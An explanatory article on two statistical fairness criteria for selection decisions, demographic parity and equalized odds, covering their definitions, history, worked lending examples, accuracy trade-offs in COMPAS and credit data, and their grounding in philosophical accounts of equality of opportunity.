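# Equalized odds and demographic parity: equality of opportunity or compensation for past discrimination

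## The two criteria and the selection problem they address

Demographic parity and equalized odds are statistical tests of fairness for decisions that select some people from a larger pool, such as applicants for a job, a loan or a university place. Demographic parity holds when the decision-maker selects the same share of every group, with groups usually defined by race, sex or age. Equalized odds holds when the selection rate for qualified applicants is the same in every group, and so is the rate for unqualified applicants. Both tests apply to decisions made by people as well as by computer programs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds under that name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes both tests as among the dominant fairness criteria in data science.

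### A selection decision

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses the example of a bank that receives more mortgage applications than its staff can investigate. The bank cannot know in advance who will repay, so it builds a model from records of earlier borrowers. The model uses facts such as income, education and marital status to predict whether each new applicant will repay or default. Staff then investigate only the applicants who are predicted to repay. Years later, the bank can compare the predictions with what happened to the loans.

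Hiring and university admissions have the same structure. In both, applicants from different groups seek a good that not all of them can have, and selection relies on a prediction of who is qualified. A recorded outcome later serves as the measure of whether an applicant was qualified. Machine learning researchers call this outcome the label.

In this literature, "qualified" therefore means only that an applicant's label is positive. Somebody has to choose the label, and the choice can matter a good deal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. By that definition, a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, corresponded to a default rate of 18 per cent, but the chance of default on a particular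 new loan was only about 2 per cent. Someone who falls 90 days behind on a store card but pays the mortgage on time is labelled unqualified, even though the mortgage lender loses nothing.

In hiring, the label may be even further from ability. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) imagine an employment bureau that wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs. The bureau's records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. This label reflects employers' decisions, so if employers favoured white men for senior posts, being a white man helps a candidate count as "qualified".

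The records are also incomplete. A lender finds out whether people repay only after lending to them, so it never learns how most of its rejected applicants would have done. The credit study avoids this problem because its label covers debts to any lender known to the credit bureau. In other settings, an analyst has to estimate or assume the missing outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro warn that the measurement of the outcome may be unreliable or biased, and they make a reliable label a condition for using their criterion.

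### The rates and the criteria

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the same lender. Of these, 600 applicants from group A and 300 from group B are labeled qualified, but the lender does not know which ones.

Once the lender has decided and the outcomes are in, every applicant falls under one of four headings: qualified and selected (a true positive), unqualified but selected (a false positive), qualified but rejected (a false negative), or unqualified and rejected (a true negative). Four rates follow from these counts. Let G stand for an applicant's group. Let Y be 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 for an unqualified one, and let D be 1 if the lender selects the applicant and 0 if not. The expression P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the probability of selection given membership of group A, or more simply the share of group A that the lender selects. For any group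 g:

- The base rate is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified: P(Y = 1 | G = g).
- The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the lender selects: P(D = 1 | G = g).
- The true positive rate is the share of the group's qualified applicants whom the lender selects: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).
- The false positive rate is the share of the group's unqualified applicants whom the lender selects: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).

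People often misdefine the false positive rate. Its denominator is all unqualified applicants, including those the lender turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone the algorithm predicts to have the trait in question, which gives what is usually called the false discovery rate. Two groups can have the same value for one of these rates and very different values for the other. The meaning of "positive" also varies by field. In the criminal justice literature it is typically a prediction of high risk, which is bad for the defendant, whereas in lending and hiring it is the decision the applicant wants.

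Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Many authors call this statistical parity. Others call it independence, because the decision is then statistically independent of the group, so knowing an applicant's group gives no information about their chance of selection. Y is not in the equation, so an auditor needs only a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions. Bargh and his co-authors connect this with the criterion's place in many legal and professional frameworks, since trustworthy labels are often unavailable.

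Equalized odds holds when the true positive rates are equal and the false positive rates are equal as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues define this as independence between the decision and the group, conditional on the label. The condition is also called separation. One group may still be selected more often, but only because a larger share of that group is qualified. Some authors use false negative rates instead of true positive rates, which is equivalent because the two rates add up to one within each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines both equations into one formula that must hold for Y = 1 and for Y = 0.

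A weaker criterion requires only that qualified applicants be approved at the same rate in each group. Hardt and colleagues named it "equal opportunity", reasoning that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. They left open how to treat people who would default, so a lender can satisfy the criterion while approving bad risks far more often in one group than in the other. The name is unfortunate because political philosophers already had several rival accounts of what equality of opportunity requires. "Equal true positive rates" describes the condition without implying any of them.

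All three criteria depend only on the group, the decision and, for the two that use error rates, the label. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they ignore the facts behind a decision. They also prove that this limits what the tests can detect. One credit score might become more accurate by using the applicant's group, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. Another might use only wealth, in a society where one group is poorer. Most people would judge these scores differently, but the two situations can produce exactly the same statistics, and then no oblivious test can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their criterion as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look, not as proof that a decision is fair.

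In practice the rates are estimated from samples and are never exactly equal. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the habit of computing a single gap and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Chance alone produces large gaps in small groups, so this method raises false alarms there, and it can miss real differences in large groups.

### Where the criteria came from

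Demographic parity entered computer science through research known as discrimination-aware data mining. An early paper, *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008), showed that deleting attributes such as race or sex from the data is not enough to prevent discriminatory rules, because other attributes can stand in for them, as neighbourhood can for race. Kamiran and Calders looked at the results instead. In their table of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women had been successful. They called this gap of 40 percentage points the discrimination in the data. Demographic parity means that the same gap in a model's predictions is zero, and Kamiran and Calders looked for ways to shrink that gap while losing as little accuracy as possible.

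Criticism followed quickly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) accepted that parity has attractions but argued that it is not enough by itself. In one of their examples, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates. The firm can meet this target while taking little care to invite the strongest minority candidates, who might actually get the job. It would then have parity in interviews but still keep the group out.

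Equalized odds came out of this criticism. Hardt, who worked on both papers, objected with Price and Srebro that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and accepting unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the lender has too little data about one of the groups. They also objected that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. They thought such a predictor could hardly count as discriminatory, and equalized odds always permits it. Whether a perfect match with the label deserves that much trust depends on the label.

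In the same year, a dispute about American courts drew much wider public attention to error rates. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ProPublica reported that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The program's defenders replied that defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates, whatever their race. This property is called predictive parity, and it is a third criterion with its own literature.

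In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found close counterparts of the modern criteria in earlier research on test fairness. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychologists and educational researchers spent a decade asking when an aptitude test is fair. In 1971 Darlington briefly considered a rule that test scores should have no correlation with group membership, which is a looser form of demographic parity. Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976 Petersen and Novick stated equalized odds in full but did not recommend it, partly because they wrongly believed that it requires equal base rates.

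The debate then gradually died down. In 2001, Cole found that it had produced no generally agreed way to decide whether a test is fair. Some participants had come to think they were working on the wrong problem. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a complaint from the period that the criteria obscured the need for "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". Linn observed in 1976 that every proposed model contained value judgements, and wanted them made explicit.

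### Two justifications

Supporters of equalized odds usually defend it as equality of opportunity, meaning that equally qualified people should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Supporters of demographic parity often defend it as compensation, arguing that equal selection rates help make up for past discrimination that has held a group back.

These defences appeal to different kinds of justice. Distributive justice concerns how to share a good among people who have claims to it, and it can apply even where nobody has wronged anybody. Corrective justice concerns what someone owes for a particular wrong, so it applies only where there is a wrongdoer, a victim and a loss to repair.

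Equalized odds is usually treated as a principle for distributing places, and demographic parity as compensation for past discrimination. This pairing is disputed. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats both criteria as special cases of equality of opportunity. On that view, equalized odds has no special link to that ideal.

The pairing does not hold in the early papers either. Kamiran and Calders object that the records of their imagined employment bureau misrepresent what employers should look for. They use equal selection rates to get around bad labels, not to compensate anyone. Dwork and colleagues do use demographic parity for what they call "fair affirmative action", and they mention a hypothetical firm with special legal status because of past discrimination against the group. But they describe at more length a philosophy of affirmative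 action based on unrealised potential. On this view, unequal access to resources may have left people's abilities undeveloped, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. This argument is closer to equality of opportunity than to compensation.

Equalized odds can also be remedial. Under the earlier score that uses only wealth, people from the poorer group who would repay their loans still tend to get lower scores than equally reliable people from the richer group, because they have less money. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to adjust the scores by group, in the poorer group's favour. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes the adjustment as "some sort of affirmative action" and says that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. The adjustment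 here compensates for the inaccuracy of the lender's own score, and the lender would have to make it even if past discrimination had not caused the difference in wealth.

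## How far each criterion equalizes selection

Demographic parity requires two groups to have equal selection rates. Equalized odds allows the rates to differ but limits the gap, and simple arithmetic gives its exact size.

### The gap under equalized odds

Everyone a lender selects is either qualified or unqualified. A group's selection rate is therefore an average of its true positive rate and its false positive rate, weighted by how many of its members are qualified and how many are not. This is an instance of what textbooks call the law of total probability. For any group:

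selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate, T, and the same false positive rate, F. Write b for a group's base rate. Its selection rate is then bT + (1 − b)F, which rearranges to F + b(T − F). Subtracting group B's rate from group A's cancels the first F and leaves:

gap in selection rates = (T − F) × gap in base rates

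McNamara (2019) proved this result in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. T − F measures how well the lender's decisions separate qualified from unqualified applicants. For a perfect predictor, T is 1 and F is 0, so the selection rates differ by exactly as much as the base rates. A lender who selects at random accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, so T − F is 0 and the selection rates are equal. Real predictors fall between these two cases. McNamara concludes that equalized odds partly equalizes selection rates whenever base rates differ, the decisions contain some errors, and qualified applicants are selected more often than unqualified ones. Most lenders, employers and universities meet these conditions.

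The lender again has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 600 are qualified in group A and 300 in group B. If it selects 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones in each group, it selects 480 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group A, or 56 per cent of the group. From group B it selects 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people, or 38 per cent. The base rates are 30 points apart and the selection rates 18 points apart, which matches the formula (0.6 × 30 = 18).

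A worse predictor, with true and false positive rates of 60 and 40 per cent, selects 52 per cent of group A and 46 per cent of group B, so the gap shrinks to 6 points. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, the lower selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher one. The worse predictor passes (46/52 is 88 per cent), while the better one fails (38/56 is 68 per cent). Yet the qualified members of group B are worse off, because the lender now selects 180 of them instead of 240. Group B's overall rate rises only because the lender also accepts 280 of its unqualified members, twice as many as before.

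The gap narrows because of the predictor's errors, and the amount of narrowing has no fixed relation to the size of any past wrong. The formula does not depend on why the base rates differ. In the mortgage example that Bargh and colleagues use, experienced workers repay more often than younger ones because their finances are steadier. That difference can exist without anyone having wronged the younger workers. If the same base rates had resulted from decades of exclusion from good jobs, equalized odds would lead to the same selection rates. A larger injustice may well leave a larger gap in base rates, and equalized odds then removes more percentage points, but the share of the gap it removes depends only on T and F. A lender who buys better data and moves from the second predictor to the first triples the gap in selection rates from 6 points to 18, although the past is the same. McNamara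 suggests that partial equalization can count as "algorithmic affirmative action", a phrase that fits the direction of the effect better than its size.

The theorem implies that an imperfect predictor that reproduces the whole base-rate gap must violate equalized odds. McNamara illustrates this with ProPublica's records of 7,214 criminal cases in Broward County, Florida. A standard statistical model, trained on 70 per cent of the records, estimated each remaining person's risk of reoffending. The average estimate was 55.2 per cent for African Americans and 40.7 per cent for everyone else, close to the observed rates of 54.1 and 39.9 per cent. But the estimates also differed between the two groups when people had the same outcome. Among people who did not reoffend, the average estimate was 47.8 per cent for African Americans and 36.2 per cent for others, and among those who did, it was 61.5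 and 47.4 per cent.

This model separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders poorly. Its estimates average 55.7 per cent for reoffenders and 41.4 per cent for non-reoffenders, so T − F is only about 0.14 if one treats each estimate as a chance of being labelled high risk. The theorem implies that if reoffenders and non-reoffenders in both groups had received these averages, the groups' predicted rates would have differed by about 2 points instead of 14.5. Equalized odds therefore comes close to demographic parity when predictors are this weak.

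Error rates are never exactly equal in practice, so McNamara also proved an approximate version. Suppose each group's true positive rate may differ from the overall one by a proportion δ, and likewise for the false positive rate. The gap in selection rates then stays within δβ of its value under the exact formula, where

β = (b_A + b_B)T + (2 − b_A − b_B)F

If true and false positive rates can each vary by a proportion δ in either direction, the gap between the two groups' selection rates can change by up to δ times the sum of those rates under exact equality. For the better predictor, that sum is 0.56 + 0.38 = 0.94, and the gap under exact equality is 0.18. If δ is 5 per cent, true positive rates can range from 76 to 84 per cent and false positive rates from 19 to 21 per cent, so the gap must lie between about 13 and 23 points. Demographic parity is possible only if δ is at least 0.18/0.94,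 or about 19 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the worse predictor. An auditor who tolerates small differences in error rates might therefore pass a weak predictor on both criteria but could not pass a strong one on both.

### When both criteria can hold

Demographic parity requires the gap in selection rates to be zero. If equalized odds also holds, either the base rates are equal or the true positive rate T equals the false positive rate F, in which case the decisions carry no information about who is qualified. This conflict was known before 2019, as was the separate conflict between equalized odds and equal predictive value. McNamara added that equalized odds also prevents the selection gap from matching the full base-rate gap, unless the predictor is perfect.

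Bargh and colleagues prove the conflict again and illustrate it on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. All the ways of selecting 30 per cent of a group lie on one straight line, which slopes downwards because each place given to a qualified applicant leaves one fewer for the unqualified. The slope is 1 − 1/b, where b is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes. These lines cross only where the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 30 per cent, which amounts to a lottery in which everyone has a 30 per cent chance of selection.

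In their mortgage example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, as do 200 of 2,000 younger workers. A bank whose predictor has a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups preselects 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the younger ones. The bank could preselect 30 per cent of each group and still pick out 70 per cent of those in each group who will repay, but it would have to accept 26 per cent of the younger applicants who will not repay on time and only 10 per cent of the experienced ones. Demographic parity is thus compatible with equal true positive rates, which are only part of what equalized odds requires, but the bank then selects unqualified applicants at different rates in the two groups.

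Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, are concerned about auditors using demographic parity on its own. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks organisations that use profiling to check whether they select groups in proportion to their share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that this check is mathematically the same as demographic parity. An audit for the Dutch student finance agency used it to examine investigations into whether students were entitled to their grants. Such an audit can miss unequal error rates when selection rates are equal, and it can flag a predictor whose error rates are the same in every group. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend looking at base rates before drawing conclusions from selection rates, even if the base rates can only be estimated.

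### What demographic parity changes

Suppose the lender with the better predictor now has to satisfy demographic parity. It has 940 places, which it had split 560 to group A and 380 to group B, and it must now give each group 470. The crudest way is to randomly reject 90 of the applicants it had flagged for selection in group A and randomly accept 90 of those it had not flagged in group B.

About 77 of the 90 people the lender rejects from group A are qualified. Of the 90 it adds from group B, only about 9 are qualified, because the 620 unflagged applicants there include just 60 qualified people. Most of the benefit therefore goes to unqualified members of group B. The chance of selection falls from 80 to 67 per cent for qualified members of group A and rises from 80 to 83 per cent for qualified members of group B. The lender selects about 652 qualified people in total, down from 720.

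A lender with a graded score could lose less by rejecting its weakest flagged applicants and accepting the strongest unflagged ones, but the random method makes it easy to compare predictors of different quality. In the table, each lender keeps the same number of places as before and divides them equally between the groups.

| True and false positive rates | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people selected | Qualified people selected after parity |
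|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 60% | 30% | 900 | 750 |
| 80% and 20% | 56% | 38% | 720 | 652 |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 46% | 540 | 526 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 450 | 450 |

Demographic parity reduces accuracy more when the predictor is better, because there is a larger gap in selection rates to close. Equalized odds does not reduce accuracy when the predictor is perfect, but reduces it a lot when the predictor works much better for one group than for another. Suppose the lender could select 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones in group A, but 80 and 20 per cent in group B. If it cannot improve its predictions for group B, it can match the rates by making those for group A worse. It would randomly reject one in eight of the group A applicants it predicted to be qualified and accept one in eight of the rest. The number of qualified people it selects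 from group A would fall from 540 to 480, and nobody in group B would gain.

### The credit-score case study

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* compared the cost of these rules to a lender, using American credit scores from 2003 for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. Hardt and his co-authors imagined a lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of its borrowers avoid default, so one bad loan wipes out the profit on about four and a half good ones. They worked out the most profitable policy under each rule.

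| Rule | Policy | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | The most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | Cut-offs that approve the same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cut-offs per group, with a lottery for scores in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Cut-offs that approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

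The race-blind policy costs the lender almost nothing, but black applicants who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would not default. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters have the easiest time getting a loan.

The large difference between equalized odds and equalizing only true positive rates arises because the score predicted defaults best for white borrowers. A lender that only has to equalize true positive rates can use this extra accuracy to turn away white people who would default. Equalized odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then have a harder time getting loans than defaulters from other groups. Under equalized odds, the lender has to treat every group as if it were as hard to predict as the hardest one. It also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to borrow.

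These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the scores are more than twenty years old and the lender is hypothetical. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, partly because the higher default rate made the difference between equalized odds and equal true positive rates easier to see. The calculation also assumes that the score does not change, but they expected a lender that bears the cost of poor predictions to collect better data on the groups it predicts badly, which would make equalized odds cheaper over time.

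The order of the rules can also change. The groups here had very different base rates. If two groups had the same base rate but the score worked far better for one of them, demographic parity could reduce performance less than equalized odds.

### Accuracy costs in criminal justice and elsewhere

A more recent test, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, uses data from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. The law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information-systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai trained many versions of a model by reweighting and relabelling the records. For each criterion, they compared the most accurate version with one adjusted to satisfy that criterion. The favourable decision here is a low-risk label.

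The main data set has 60,789 records with COMPAS scores but no information about what people did later, so accuracy on this data appears to mean agreement with COMPAS's own rating. A second data set records whether police arrested people again within two years. Its published counts cover 1,244 people and allow the same comparison using actual arrests. The table shows accuracy before and after the adjustment.

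| Criterion | Main data, Black people | Main data, others | Arrest data, Black people | Arrest data, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 76.0% → 52.5% | 81.9% → 78.2% | 72.6% → 59.4% | 75.8% → 72.4% |
| Equalized odds | 73.8% → 69.2% | 80.4% → 81.7% | 74.6% → 74.2% | 78.5% → 77.5% |

The results for the two criteria differ widely, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call them equivalent. In the main data, demographic parity lowers accuracy by 23.5 points for Black people and 3.7 points for everyone else. Equalized odds lowers it by 4.5 points for Black people and raises it by 1.3 points for everyone else.

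In the arrest data, the model adjusted for parity equalizes selection rates by giving nearly everybody a low-risk label (98 per cent of Black people and 99 per cent of others). It also satisfies equalized odds almost perfectly, since in both groups it labels as low risk more than 99 per cent of the people with no new arrest and about 95 per cent of those with one. This is the case in which both criteria hold because T and F are nearly the same. A lender with 940 places could not approve nearly everybody, so the study does not show how much parity would reduce accuracy if low-risk labels were scarcer.

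The model adjusted for equalized odds does not satisfy that criterion in the arrest data. Among people with no new arrest, it labels 92 per cent of Black people and 97 per cent of others as low risk, which is reasonably close. Among people whom the police arrested again, the figures are 51 and 72 per cent. McNamara's theorem also shows the violation. Under equalized odds, the two groups' rates of low-risk labels cannot differ by more than their shares with no new arrest, but here the rates differ by 15 points and the shares by only 13.5. The small loss of accuracy therefore comes from moving closer to equalized odds, and fully satisfying the criterion might reduce accuracy further.

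In other data sets, the loss of accuracy varies widely. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the cut-offs of models in eight evaluations, from lending to education. For each of three types of model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, imposing demographic parity removed about 96 per cent of the gap between racial groups. Two of the models lost about 15 points of accuracy, and the third lost 1.

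In data from the online lender Lending Club, one model reached near-equal rates across income groups in a way similar to the COMPAS result. Before the adjustment, it predicted that fewer than 4 per cent of borrowers would default. Afterwards, it predicted that about 40 per cent of every group would default, which was twice the actual rate. Narla points out that the adjusted models, unlike the originals, also gave equal weight to accuracy on positive and negative cases. Some of the change in accuracy may therefore be unrelated to fairness.

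Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that a drop in measured accuracy may not be a real drop in accuracy. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, especially a violent one, but the available records show whom the police arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, while police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. So a model that predicts arrests less accurately might predict crime just as well or better.

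They make a similar point about mortgages. An earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai used American applications from 2019. An adjusted model reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 points, but accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and almost 2 for the rest. However, the labels in that study recorded whether the original lender had approved each application. A "false positive" was therefore an applicant the model approved but the lender had rejected, and some of those applicants might have repaid.

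This is a good reason not to treat every drop in accuracy as a loss to society, but it does not show that the adjusted models are better. Neither data set contains the outcome that matters, so nobody can check whether the adjustment moved the predictions closer to it. Biased arrest records could justify giving more Black defendants a low-risk label, but how many more depends on the size of the bias, which neither criterion measures.

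## The equality-of-opportunity argument for equalized odds

Under equalized odds, selection rates still differ whenever base rates differ and the predictor works better than chance. Anyone who defends the criterion as a standard of fairness has to explain why this gap is acceptable when a gap in error rates is not. The usual explanation appeals to equality of opportunity:

1. Unequal prospects are acceptable when they reflect only what people are accountable for, and unfair when they reflect anything else.
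2. The label captures exactly what people are accountable for.
3. Therefore, people with the same label should have the same prospects of selection, whatever their group.

The argument depends on both the inequalities the opening premise permits and those it forbids. Suppose again that 600 applicants from group A and 300 from group B will repay their loans. If repaying is their own doing, the lender may approve more people from group A, so fairness does not require demographic parity. But the lender must not favour either group among the people who will repay or among those who will default, which is what equalized odds requires.

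Most accounts of equality of opportunity include something like the opening premise, although they disagree about what people are accountable for. The claim about the label ties the argument to equalized odds in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike is not enough to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity. Two borrowers may be alike because both will repay, or because they have the same credit score. Someone who thinks the label captures what people are accountable for has a reason to compare borrowers who will repay, whatever their scores.

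### Hardt, Price and Srebro's own reasons

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro give reasons for equalized odds that mostly concern prediction. They treat the label as the true outcome and do not argue from accountability. Equalized odds permits a perfect predictor and becomes easier to meet as predictions improve. A lender that tries to predict well for everybody, and not only for the majority, is therefore also working towards equal error rates.

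The argument also concerns who bears the burden of uncertainty. Without a fairness rule, the lender in the earlier example approves 90 per cent of qualified applicants in group A but only 80 per cent in group B. It turns away reliable borrowers from group B twice as often, so they bear the burden of its ignorance. Equalized odds shifts this burden to the lender, which then has a financial reason to collect better data.

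However, if the lender can match the rates only by making worse decisions about group A, reliable borrowers in that group share the burden because they lose loans. Who bears the burden therefore depends on whether the lender can get better data at a reasonable price.

Both reasons also depend on the label being the right guide for the decision. Hardt and colleagues give three examples of a favourable label: not defaulting on a loan, being admitted to a college and receiving a promotion. The last two are decisions made by selectors, like those in the hiring records of Kamiran and Calders's employment bureau. A program that predicts these decisions perfectly therefore reproduces any favouritism in them and still satisfies equalized odds.

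Hardt and colleagues wanted a test that avoids subjective interpretation of an applicant's individual features. They mention a White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, but they do not discuss what philosophers have meant by equal opportunity. Anyone who defends their criterion as a form of equal opportunity has to interpret the label and explain why it should count as a fair measure of a person.

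### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

Philosophers have several rival conceptions of equality of opportunity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, these conceptions share the idea that inequality can be justified as long as certain factors did not decide who succeeded. They differ in how many factors they rule out.

Formal equality of opportunity rules out relatively few obstacles. Its weakest version requires only that no law or threat keeps anyone from competing. Stronger versions also rule out nepotism and discrimination by race or sex, and many require that the best-qualified applicant get the position. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this last requirement "meritocratic", whereas an earlier entry includes it in formal equality of opportunity. Researchers on algorithmic fairness generally follow the earlier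 usage.

The philosopher Bernard Williams showed the limits of this conception in 1962 with an imaginary society that honours its warriors above everyone else. Warriors once came only from rich families. After a reform, anyone may compete to become a warrior, and the strongest are chosen. But the poor are so badly fed that the warriors still all come from rich families. The competition is open and strength is a relevant qualification, so the society satisfies formal equality of opportunity, but a poor child has no realistic chance of becoming a warrior.

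The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a more demanding principle, fair equality of opportunity. It still requires that positions be open to all and go to qualified people, but adds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". In Williams's society, the principle would require feeding the poor properly. If rich parents then paid for private sword lessons, it would apply to that advantage too.

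Rawls's principle leaves the meaning of "talent" unclear. Upbringing and schooling shape adults' abilities, so a principle meant to remove the effects of class seems to need a measure of native talent. Employers and universities, however, usually select for developed ability. A tall, athletic person who has never touched a basketball may have great native talent for the game, but is hardly better qualified for the team than a shorter player who has trained for years. This matters for equalized odds because labels such as job performance and loan repayment reflect people as upbringing and schooling have shaped them, rather than their native talent.

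Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls. They object to inequalities that come from natural talent as well as class, because nobody chooses either, and accept only those that come from choices people are responsible for.

The conceptions also differ in what they apply to. Equality of opportunity can be a rule for individual selections or an ideal for a whole society, and a society can satisfy one without the other. The encyclopedia describes a society in which racial groups discriminate against each other so evenly that everyone has the same overall chance of success, although individual hiring decisions are discriminatory. In the opposite case, every employer hires strictly on merit, but only some children get the chance to develop the merit that employers look for. Equalized odds is a rule for selections, so it can express at most the part of equality of opportunity that concerns selections.

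### The model of circumstance and effort

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Loi, Gummadi and Krause turn the argument for equalized odds into a theorem. They start from a model that economists use to measure equality of opportunity, which divides everything that affects how well a person does into circumstance, c, and effort, e. Circumstance is whatever people are not accountable for, such as their parents' wealth. Effort is whatever they are accountable for, which here includes talent and ambition because Rawls allows both to affect success.

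A policy then determines how much utility, U, people get. The policy satisfies what the economists call Rawlsian equality of opportunity if, for every level of effort e, any two circumstances c and c′, and every amount of utility u:

P(U ≤ u | c, e) = P(U ≤ u | c′, e)

Under equality of opportunity, people who make the same effort have the same probability of each possible result, whatever their circumstances. The model compares effort directly between people, so it requires that neither circumstances nor the policy influence effort. The economist John Roemer drops this requirement and compares people only with others in the same circumstances.

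Heidari and colleagues apply the model to predictions. The predictor takes the place of the policy, and group membership is part of circumstance. For each applicant they define two quantities. Actual utility is what the applicant gets from the decision. Effort-based utility is what the applicant should get, going only by factors for which they are accountable. It takes the place of effort in the model. The difference between the two is the applicant's advantage:

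advantage = actual utility − effort-based utility

Suppose a company uses a program to set salaries. If an employee's education and experience merit 50,000 dollars and the program sets 45,000, the employee's advantage is −5,000 dollars. Equality of opportunity allows the program to make errors, but it requires that people who merit the same salary have the same chances of gaining or losing from those errors.

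Heidari and colleagues make two assumptions to derive equalized odds. The first is that selection is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection 0, so actual utility equals the decision, D. The second is that effort-based utility equals the label, Y, so qualified applicants should get 1 and unqualified applicants 0. An applicant's advantage is then D − Y.

| Applicant | Decision | Should get (Y) | Gets (D) | Advantage (D − Y) |
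|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Selected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qualified | Rejected | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unqualified | Selected | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Unqualified | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qualified applicants have an advantage of 0 if the lender selects them and −1 if it doesn't. The share with an advantage of 0 is the true positive rate, so qualified applicants have the same chances in both groups exactly when the true positive rates are equal. Among unqualified applicants, the share with an advantage of +1 is the false positive rate, so their chances are the same in both groups exactly when the false positive rates are equal. Rawlsian equality of opportunity, as the model defines it, is therefore the same condition as equalized odds. With the lender's true positive rate of 80 per cent and false positive rate of 20 per cent, for example, a fifth of qualified applicants in each group have an undeserved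 loss and a fifth of unqualified applicants in each group have an undeserved gain.

The proof is this short because the two definitions already have the same form. Equality of opportunity compares groups among people with equal effort, and equalized odds compares them among people with equal labels. The proof assumes that effort-based utility equals the label, so these are the same people. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to adopt equalized odds, but it identifies what a person has to believe to defend the criterion as equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues present it this way. They warn that past injustice may have affected the labels, and want users to investigate the assumption in each setting before relying on it. The same model yields demographic parity if everyone has the same effort-based utility.

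The assumption that effort-based utility equals the label also implies that circumstances cannot influence the label, because the model rules out any influence of circumstances on effort. Any difference in the groups' base rates must then have another explanation. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, imagine a minority whose members other employers refuse to hire. More of its good workers are still looking for jobs, so its applicants are better qualified on average, although nobody's circumstances have affected their ability. People in different groups might also make different choices.

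Without some explanation of this kind, base rates would be equal, and equalized odds would imply demographic parity. The choice between the two criteria matters most when base rates are far apart, which in practice is often when it is hardest to believe that circumstances had no effect on the label.

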